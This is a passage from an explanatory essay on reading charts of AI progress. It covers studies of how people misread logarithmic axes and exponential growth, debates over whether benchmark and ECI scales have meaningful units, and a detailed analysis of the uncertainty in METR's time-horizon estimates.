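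Ryan and Evers have weaker evidence on forecasting. In two studies, with 266 and 403 people, forecasts from the logarithmic graph had larger errors on average, but the tests they had committed to in advance found no significant difference. They argue that those tests were badly suited to the data. Across the two axes, about three quarters of forecasts were too low. In another study, 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double. People given a logarithmic axis did no better, even though it shows doubling time directly as the steepness of the line.

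Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested whether the better axis depends on the task. They gave 95 Lithuanian students invented case numbers for three countries. On three questions about what the graph showed, 86% to 95% answered correctly with the ordinary axis, compared with 42% to 54% with the logarithmic one. But when students had to say which of two countries a third would follow, 60% were right with the ordinary axis and 96% with the logarithmic one. When asked for a number, students guessed too low with the ordinary axis and too high with the logarithmic one.

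Students often read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis as 500. The correct value is about 316, because moving halfway from one power of ten to the next multiplies the value by the square root of ten. On a time-horizon chart with gridlines at 1 hour and 10 hours, the halfway point is about 3.2 hours. Computer science students initially did no better on the tasks than language students. After a two-slide lesson, the share who read the halfway point correctly rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. The lesson came with extra labels and gridlines, so it's unclear how much the explanation itself contributed.

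Other experiments favour the logarithmic axis for forecasting. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that a logarithmic axis made growth of about 31% a day easier to anticipate. The range of the vertical axis affected people's forecasts when they saw an ordinary graph, but not when they saw a logarithmic one. Part of the reason may be that people extend straight lines well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found their extrapolations of linear trends precise and largely unbiased.

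Changing how people see a graph doesn't always change what they want done. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020), a survey experiment with 2,500 Canadians, found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement measures.

### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

Wording can matter as much as the axis. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections. Without countermeasures, infections would grow by 26% a day, doubling every three days. With countermeasures, they would grow by 9% a day, doubling every eight days. Some students saw the growth rates and others saw the doubling times. Some had to say how many people would be infected after 30 days, and others how long it would take to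 reach a million infections. None of the students studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the researchers asked them not to use calculators.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with growth rates | Median answer with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
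| Infections avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Students underestimated growth less often when they read the doubling time instead of the growth rate, and asking them about time instead of the number of infections helped more. When growth was fast, 90% of students who read the growth rate gave too low a number of infections, compared with 67% of those who read the doubling time. When the question was how long the growth would take, 42% of those who read the growth rate and 21% of those who read the doubling time gave too long a time.

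The numbers in the experiment were unusually convenient. Going from 974 to a million takes almost exactly ten doublings, which take 30 days at three days each. Errors in time also look smaller than the equivalent errors in infections, since an error of three days corresponds to a factor of two in infections. But this difference in apparent size can't explain why so many more students erred in the same direction when asked for a number of infections.

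The third row of the table is the most relevant to arguments about the pace of AI. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found that students underestimated how much a change in the growth rate matters. More than half gave an estimate of the effect that was smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. A reader who learns that METR's estimated doubling time has roughly halved will probably also underestimate how much that change matters.

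The students in the 2021 analysis showed the bias even though between 83% and 91% of them thought that most other participants had answered too low. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own answers.

Schonger and Sele recommend converting growth rates to doubling times with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth. At 9% a day, it correctly gives eight days. It fails for the yearly rates common in AI. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by 228% a year, for which the rule gives a doubling time of 0.32 years, or less than four months. With the monthly rate, 10.4%, it gives 6.9 months. For large growth factors, it is safer to use the exact formula, 12/log2(F), which gives the doubling time in months of a quantity that grows by a factor F in a year.

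### Choosing an axis and a caption

None of these experiments used a chart of AI progress, and there seems to be no published study of how readers interpret one. Advice on reading AI charts therefore has to come from work on epidemics. People who follow METR's chart may know more mathematics than the average participant, but the Lithuanian computer science students made the same mistakes as everyone else until someone explained the axis. The unit on METR's chart is also harder to understand than a count of deaths.

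| Question | Better axis | What to put in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the latest model add? | Ordinary | The old and new values |
| Has the rate of growth changed? | Logarithmic | The doubling time before and after |
| When might the trend reach a given level? | Logarithmic | The doublings left and the time they would take |

For the last question, a caption could explain that going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. If the trend continues, that is about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling and 18 months at seven. A logarithmic chart should also state that each gridline is, for example, ten times the one below, and label the most important points with their values so that readers don't have to guess them from the points' height.

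Showing both axes side by side lets readers answer all three questions. It also helps readers who mistake the logarithmic axis for an ordinary one notice their error, because the second chart has a different shape. Romano and colleagues recommend using an ordinary axis or both. Ryan and Evers, in the preprint *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, advise using logarithmic graphs only when necessary. Showing both is reasonable but untested. Romano and colleagues considered adding a group that saw both graphs, but decided to have larger groups instead. They suspected that people would look only at the ordinary one.

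### The comparison with early 2020

In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared reactions to AI with reactions to the early COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020, many politicians and commentators treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. Schrittwieser argued that people make a similar error when they see AI systems make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the work as well as humans.

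The experiments support part of this. People underestimate exponential growth, even when they know the doubling time, and a low current level makes the growth easy to dismiss. But in most of these studies the researchers supplied the growth rate or chose data that followed a known curve. Someone may understand doubling well and still doubt that AI will keep improving at its recent pace.

There is a known reason to expect cases of a contagious disease to double. Existing cases produce the new ones, so growth is proportional to the number of infections. If each infected person infects two others, each round has twice as many new cases as the one before. The same mechanism explains why the growth ends, because each infected person infects fewer others as people become immune or avoid each other.

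Time horizons have no comparable mechanism that fixes their doubling time. Infections cause more infections, but companies have to train each new model with more computing power or better methods, and how far it improves depends on what they spend and discover. AI now does some of the research, and this adds some feedback, but nobody has shown that it must keep the doubling time constant.

A steep early trend can mislead even when the mechanism behind it is known. In late March 2020, US cases were doubling every three days. If deaths had grown that fast from 18 April, they would have reached about 197,000 a week later, 3.6 times the actual number. Social distancing and other changes had already slowed the spread. The AI trend has instead steepened since Schrittwieser's essay, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is shorter than the one available in September 2025.

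## Finding out what a unit on the vertical axis means

Before asking whether AI progress is exponential or speeding up, a reader needs to know whether equal distances on a chart's vertical axis correspond to equal amounts of anything. An epidemic curve counts people, so the thousandth infection adds as much as the first. Charts of AI progress have no such obvious unit. METR's chart uses hours of human work, Epoch AI's uses points, and many others use the percentage of a test that a model gets right.

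### Orderings, intervals and ratios

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners, but the gap between first and second could be a tenth of a second or ten minutes.

Celsius is an interval scale. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is the freezing point of water rather than the absence of heat. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales, where zero means none of the quantity, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one in any unit.

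Progress is "accelerating" if its gains get larger over equal periods, and comparing gains takes at least an interval scale. It is "exponential" if it grows by the same factor in each period, and comparing those factors takes a ratio scale. Suppose an oven goes from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius in equal periods. Its temperature seems to double twice, but in Fahrenheit it goes from 50 to 68 to 104, rising 36% and then 53%. The second gain is twice the first on both scales, so the acceleration is real, but the doubling depends on where zero is on the Celsius scale.

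If a scale only ranks models, it can't show whether progress is accelerating. Suppose four models come out a year apart and each is better than the last. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4 describe their order correctly, but so do 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1, 1.4, 1.7, 2. Progress looks steady with the first set of scores, exponential with the second and slowing with the third.

Benchmark percentages are a ratio scale for the number of problems solved, but as a measure of ability they usually give an ordering at best. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives the example of a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. The jump could mean that a new training method made the model better at mathematics generally, or that the model picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. Sometimes even the order is doubtful. In December 2025, one of Google's Gemini 3 models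 seemed to solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest set, while another seemed to solve about 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through scores on four percentage-based tests in early 2026. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) extends his curve for GDPval, a test that compares AI work with that of human experts. The curve stood at 87% on 5 March and had a doubling time of 237 days. It would have passed 100% around 21 April, and by summer it would have implied that AI beat the experts an impossible 110% of the time.

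The newsletter is right about that, but its conclusion that AI itself is improving more slowly doesn't follow from flattening scores either. If successive models score 90%, 95% and 97.5%, the gain shrinks from five points to two and a half, but the error rate halves both times. Calling this a slowdown assumes that a percentage point is a fixed amount of ability, which is also the assumption behind the exponential curve.

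### One history, two shapes

The same puzzle arises with the two best-known measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points, GPT-5 has 150 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 174. The gains were 20 points in the 14 months to August 2025 and 24 points in the following 15 months, which is close to a straight line. By contrast, METR estimated a time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. Horizons grew by about three and a half hours from the beginning of AI to GPT-5, and by up to about 23 hours in the 15 months after it.

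If 5 ECI points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when the index launched, the conversion would be

h = h0 · 2^((C − C0)/5)

where C is a model's score and h its horizon, and C0 and h0 belong to some reference model. The two charts then differ only in which improvements they treat as equal. On the ECI chart, going from 130 to 150 is as big a step as going from 150 to 170. On a chart of hours with an ordinary axis, going from 1 hour to 2 is as big as going from 26 to 27.

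Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a 10-point jump on its ECI scale should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, won't necessarily rise in step with ECI points.

If the number of hours measured capability, each doubling would add as much capability as all earlier progress combined. At the latest rate, the past 3.6 months would have brought as large an advance as the whole period from the first computers to the summer of 2026. The number of hours did grow by that much, but it is hard to believe that capability did.

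Both shapes could be natural because large tasks contain smaller ones. A program consists of modules, a module of functions and a function of lines. Suppose a piece at each level contains five pieces from the level below and takes a person five times as long. An AI that climbs one level a year makes steady progress in levels, while the human working time for the tasks it can do grows fivefold each year. Some of the exponential growth may therefore come from how human working time increases with complexity, rather than from anything peculiar to AI.

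### How the method of scoring sets the spacing

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. The method makes no assumption about how capability changes over time, so the straightness of the ECI line is not built into the index. It does assume that a lead in capability turns into a higher score according to a logistic function, and that choice determines how far apart the models end up.

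Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark. Here are the gains in ability under three possible rules:

| Rule linking ability to score | Gain from 50% to 75% | Gain from 75% to 90% | Progress appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic function | 1.10 | 1.10 | Steady |
| Normal (bell) curve | 0.67 | 0.61 | Slowing |
| One error in a chain of steps ruins the result | 1.27 | 1.45 | Accelerating |

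The logistic rule measures ability by the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are 1, 3 and 9, so each step triples them. The bell curve measures ability in standard deviations, and the chain rule counts how many times the expected number of errors has halved. All three rules put the models in the same order, but each has its own units, so comparisons are meaningful only within a row.

More data can rule out some of these functions, but only with a further assumption. Epoch AI's method assumes that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how steeply scores rise, but that their curves otherwise have the same shape. If the shapes actually differ, the method's ranking of the models will still be mostly right, but the distances between them will be wrong.

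*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two curves to the same results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. One was METR's logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, and the other had success decay exponentially with human time itself. The two curves ranked the models very similarly, but the horizons they gave were only of the same order of magnitude. That agreement is enough to say that one model beats another, but not to decide whether the latest gain was larger than the one before.

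The choice of tests also matters. METR (2026) explains in a note on the limitations of time horizons that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Most benchmark developers do the same, because a test that every model passes or fails is useless for comparing them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that a combined index may therefore contain too many tasks around the level of the models that existed at the time. Benchmarks also resemble one another, so 20 of them with the same trend might amount to only about three independent observations.

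This could bend a line even if models were improving steadily. Suppose AI companies start training models to reason in many steps around the time benchmark designers publish a batch of multi-step reasoning tests. The newest models pull ahead on those tests, and the index rises as if their general capability had jumped. If companies instead focus on skills that no benchmark covers, the line flattens while the models go on improving.

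Both the ECI and METR's time horizons show faster progress since about 2024, when reasoning models and many harder reasoning tests appeared. Their agreement is some evidence of a real speedup, but weaker than it would be if the two measures used unrelated tests.

### Where METR's hours stretch

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line assumption with a flexible function f:

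log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log2 t)

As before, p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The AI's ability is α, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian made f a spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease. They used the same f for all 26 AIs. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, which did no better than straight lines.

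The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, tasks that take a person 25 minutes are on average barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 3 minutes.

Because of the flat region, equal tenfold gains can require different amounts of improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty in the flat region and 1 unit above it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both 3.3 doublings, but an AI has to improve by 0.33 units for the first and 3.3 units for the second. The two gains have the same height on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ little in their chances of success at any task length.

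They also fitted a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities between tasks from the same family. It also accounts for repeated attempts at a task tending to have the same result, which makes them less informative than independent attempts. If attempts were independent, an AI would be expected to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it tried. The actual share was 83%.

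Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the fit. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from GPT-4's generation. For some of these, the horizon estimated from the new curve lies outside METR's original confidence interval. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new curve comes from the combined results for all the AIs.

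None of this overturns the long trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. The flat region covers 3.9 of the nearly 16 doublings between GPT-2's 2 seconds and today's 27 hours. The part of the chart around 2023 and 2024 needs more careful reading, because horizons there could rise a lot after a small improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities themselves, the α values, matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling, with an R² of 0.996 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for). Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. METR's points are therefore a very good record of ability on the suite but a slightly distorted record of task length. Someone could replace the hours on METR's logarithmic axis with evenly spaced points of ability and leave every dot where it is.

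*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes METR's regression of the logarithm of the horizon on release date, which had an R² of 0.98, as the basis for concluding that capabilities grow exponentially. The high R² shows that the dots lie close to a straight line, but it supports "horizons grow by a constant factor each year" and "ability rises by a constant number of points each year" equally well.

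The conversion from time to difficulty could also change for tasks longer than 30 hours, where the data stop. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance for it to remain a straight line. If it has another flat stretch, say from one week to one month, a small improvement in the models will raise horizons from one end of that range to the other, which will look like an explosion. Horizons will stall on a steep stretch, and people will say progress has slowed even though the models are improving as fast as ever.

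### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues write that if the trend continues, AI in 2030 will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. According to their supplement, they divided each of METR's 80% horizons by GPT-4's. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these ratios for ten OpenAI models, which gave a doubling time of about seven months, and extended the line to the end of 2030.

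All of this is valid as a statement about task length, because hours have a true zero and one task can therefore be 5000 times as long as another. The extrapolation might fail, but so far it looks too slow. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. If today's best models have a slope like GPT-5's, their 80% horizon is about 5 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that horizon would reach 83 hours in early 2028.

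The step that fails is the change of name. O'Neill and colleagues measured task length, called it "task difficulty" in one figure and "capabilities" in the next, and kept the multiplier. Dividing by GPT-4's value had removed the minutes, so nothing on the axis was left to remind a reader what had grown 5000-fold. Other measures of the same forecast give other numbers:

| What changes between GPT-4 and the 2030 forecast | By how much |
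|---|---|
| Length of task at 80% success | 5000 times |
| Odds of success on a given task, with GPT-5's slope | About 1000 times |
| ECI score, at 5 points per doubling | About 61 points |

A 5000-fold increase is 12.3 doublings. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76 and adds about 5 ECI points. A gain in ECI points can't be expressed as a multiple, because the index has no true zero. Each row describes the forecast fairly, and none is a better measure of capability than the others.

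Usefulness also doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the hours, as METR points out about its own measure in a note on limitations. An AI with twice the horizon may need a person to step in half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. O'Neill and colleagues do caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Their forecast would be more accurate if it said that by 2030, AI will succeed four times out of five on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about two weeks. This is still a striking forecast, and people will be able to check it.

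### Does the logarithmic axis create the exponential?

Linear growth flattens on a logarithmic axis, because a quantity that grows from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 rises by ever smaller steps there. METR's data form a straight line on a logarithmic axis and curve steeply upward on an ordinary one. A reader commenting on Gary Marcus's post *Misplaced panic over AI progress* wrongly asserts that linear progress looks exponential on a logarithmic scale, and that an ordinary axis would show steady, incremental gains. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, doesn't make this argument in the post.

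A better objection is that the logarithm enters earlier, when METR relates success to the logarithm of task length. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong user shash42 argued that this method produces the exponential trend "almost tautologically". To show this, shash42 reproduced the trend using only the overall percentage of tasks each model solved, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope, ignoring which tasks each model had solved. One commenter found it a bit circular to assume a logarithmic scale for competence and then discover that competence rises in a straight line on it.

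The demonstration is correct. METR's tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain 6% of them. A series of models whose success rate rose 6 percentage points a year would therefore double its horizon every year.

But the spacing of the tasks doesn't produce the exponential. We can see this with an imaginary second suite whose tasks are spread evenly from zero to 30 hours on an ordinary scale. For simplicity, we'll assume that a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.

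| Model's horizon | Score with even spacing on a logarithmic scale | Score with even spacing on an ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 7% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 95% | 53% |

Scores rise by 6 points at a time on the first suite and double on the second, but the horizons are the same in both. Designers can make progress look slow or explosive on a chart of scores by choosing which task lengths to include, but they can't change how long a task takes a person. The result also doesn't depend on the logistic function. A METR employee replied to shash42 that many other curves for success against task length give the same exponential trend.

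*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* questions most benchmark charts but makes an exception for time horizons, which it counts among the "natural" metrics, those that estimate a quantity in the real world. People plan and pay for work by the hour, so the unit has a meaning outside the chart.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call human time an arbitrary measure of difficulty. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They suspect that one could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would succeed half the time on each. They also ask where songwriting belongs on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about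 five years on "Hallelujah".

These examples show that no single number of hours describes what a model can do across all tasks. Hours can still be useful for a given set of tasks if human time predicts an AI's success on them. Human time predicts success well on METR's software suite, apart from the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found. On video understanding, METR found only a weak relationship, so most of Marcus and Davis's criticism would be fair if the same chart were drawn for video tasks.

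Even for software, a task's length in hours depends on who is timed. METR's note says that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed, and that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen tasks by about 25%. Such a change affects the doubling time only if it multiplies the lengths of long and short tasks by different factors. Suppose the time a more expert group takes on a task is proportional to t^0.8, where t is METR's figure. Measured in that group's hours, horizons still grow exponentially, but a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.6/0.8, or 4.5 months.

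METR had few timings for its longer tasks. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The exponential shape of the trend is therefore more certain than its exact rate.

So METR's chart shows real exponential growth in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured in human working time, and the choice of axis didn't create it. Marcus and Davis are right that this isn't the same as exponential growth in intelligence, which nobody has a unit for. But without a unit, nobody can show that intelligence is growing slowly either, and a straight line in ECI points isn't evidence that AI's effects will arrive gradually.

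## Judging how uncertain each measured point is

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A confidence interval is a range of values consistent with the data under a stated statistical model. On a logarithmic axis, this one extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. The whole range is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

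A single point with an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's can't show that progress has sped up or slowed down. The model looked like a leap over Opus 4.5, which had come out only two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about 5 hours. But its interval includes the 6 to 7 hours expected if horizons had kept doubling every seven months.

### Too few long tasks

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random samples of its data. It draws task families at random from the 80 or so in its suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from each family and attempts at each task. It fits the success curve to this sample and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The width therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

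Few of the tasks were hard enough to test Opus 4.6 well. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. Those five provide much of the evidence about where its success rate falls below half. If we draw 19 tasks at random from these 19, allowing repeats, about one sample in 11 has two or fewer of these failures, and one in ten has eight or more. (METR's procedure is more complicated because it draws whole families of tasks.) In a sample with very few failures, the model seems able to do almost everything, so the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. This is why the interval extends much further up than down.

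Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR went from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. As a rule, the width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's researchers said the team had made the fewest tasks that gave acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive. The team had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people. Extra attempts at the same tasks would add much less information, because they tend to have the same result.

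Two models tested on the same tasks share some of the error. If the long tasks happen to be easy, both models' horizons come out too long, so the ratio between them is more certain than either value. Even so, Thomas Kwa of METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Other ways to analyse the same results

The bootstrap holds METR's formula and human times fixed. In a research note of 20 March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry examined how changing them affects the estimates.

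| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's first estimate, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min |
| After METR corrected a mistake in the fit, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values are inside the interval, but the four alternatives are lower than the corrected estimate, and the last is almost at the interval's lower end. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

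### Why failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Barry changed all its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The fitted horizon and slope are the ones that make the observed passes and fails as probable as possible. If a curve gives the model a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the model fails, that failure makes the whole record 1,000 times less probable. If the curve gives it a 98% chance, the factor is only 50. A few such failures therefore lead to a shallower curve. The curve still has to match the results on tasks of several hours, so flattening it lowers the predicted success rate on shorter tasks and raises it on longer ones. METR's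 suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there were few results to limit that rise.

Here are two curves that both predict 60% success on six-hour tasks, with slopes chosen to resemble Barry's result:

| | Slope β = 0.6 | Slope β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-minute tasks | 98% | 99.8% |
| 80% horizon | 1 h 10 min | 2 h 8 min |
| Success on six-hour tasks | 60% | 60% |
| 50% horizon | 11 h 48 min | 9 h 12 min |

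The 80% horizon has a similar oddity. Kwa points out that a model can lower it by doing better on very long tasks, because that also makes the curve shallower.

The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March had the same effect. Its software penalized steep slopes, a common technique called regularization that prevents extreme fits. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

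Barry also tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, since people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 tries. Another averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied about 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon about twofold. The version with the same slope for all models again made the best predictions, which is a reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes to the published 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that once all models share a slope, letting the curve bend makes almost no difference for the strongest models.

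### Noise in the human times

People vary a lot in how long they take to do the same task. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where METR's researchers estimated the length themselves, 80% of their figures are within a factor of four. METR had timings for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR estimates. A task listed at 24 hours could be a 12-hour task whose length METR mistakenly doubled, or a 48-hour task whose length it halved. The suite likely contains more 12-hour tasks than 48-hour ones, so the listed length is more likely to be too high than too low. If it is too high, a model that solves the 12-hour task gets credit for 24 hours of work.

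To estimate the size of this effect, Barry used SIMEX, a method that adds extra noise, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to no noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The correction is very uncertain, because doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. As a cruder check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the long horizons.

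The horizons may be too short because METR uses only the times of people who succeed at a task. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. In a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa says METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If even some of the failures should count, the noise-adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 are too low.

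### When five tasks move a point

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five of the machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Barry traced almost all of this drop to RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 solved one of the five problems every time, and the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 solved three of those four every time and the remaining one in 86% of its attempts.

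Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation problems, where the goal is to improve a measurable result such as a program's speed. Barry suspects that the case just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

A company could gain an advantage without having the actual tasks. METR has published short descriptions of many of them. Only 14 tasks in the first suite took between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025, and training on similar problems, even for ordinary commercial reasons, could have raised a model's score on several of them. Kwa acknowledges this problem. AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can score, and METR's tasks are of that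 kind. Comparing scores on public and private tasks wouldn't reveal such training, because the training would help on both.

A model's time horizon can be very different on another set of tasks. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 37.7 hours, with an interval of 21.6 to 62.4. GPT-4's horizon is 24 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes on METR's suite. But WeirdML horizons double about every five months, which is between METR's first and latest estimates of the doubling time.

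Even the software that runs the tests can move a point. When METR switched to new software in January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes are small compared with the models' confidence intervals.

### Near the ceiling

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. By then, the strongest models solved nearly all the tasks in the suite.

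To see why estimates go wrong there, suppose METR had only ten tasks, each 16 hours long, and already knew that a model's slope was 0.8. If the model solves a share p of the tasks, its horizon is 16 · (p/(1 − p))^(1/0.8) hours.

| Tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 27 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 46 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 91 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 249 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

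Solving six tasks instead of five multiplies the estimated horizon by 1.7, while solving nine instead of eight almost triples it. Near the top, good luck on one task raises the estimate by more than bad luck lowers it, so estimates there are both noisy and too high on average. Shallow curves and overestimated long tasks add to this bias.

A ceiling can also hide progress. If one of the ten tasks has a faulty scoring program that rejects every answer, no model can solve more than nine, and the estimated horizon stays at 249 hours however much models improve.

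In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues raised the upper limit on the horizons they could measure by using tasks that, according to Newsroom America, would take people far longer than those in the original suite. A horizon of 27 hours would have been almost at the old limit.

The change of tasks makes it risky to compare the new figures with the old ones. Uncertainty in the starting point alone can turn an apparent slowdown into rapid growth. Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November is 1.2 doublings in nine months, a doubling time of almost eight months, which would look like a sharp slowdown. Starting from Barry's lowest figure, 5 hours 20 minutes, gives 2.3 doublings and a doubling time of less than four months.

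### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

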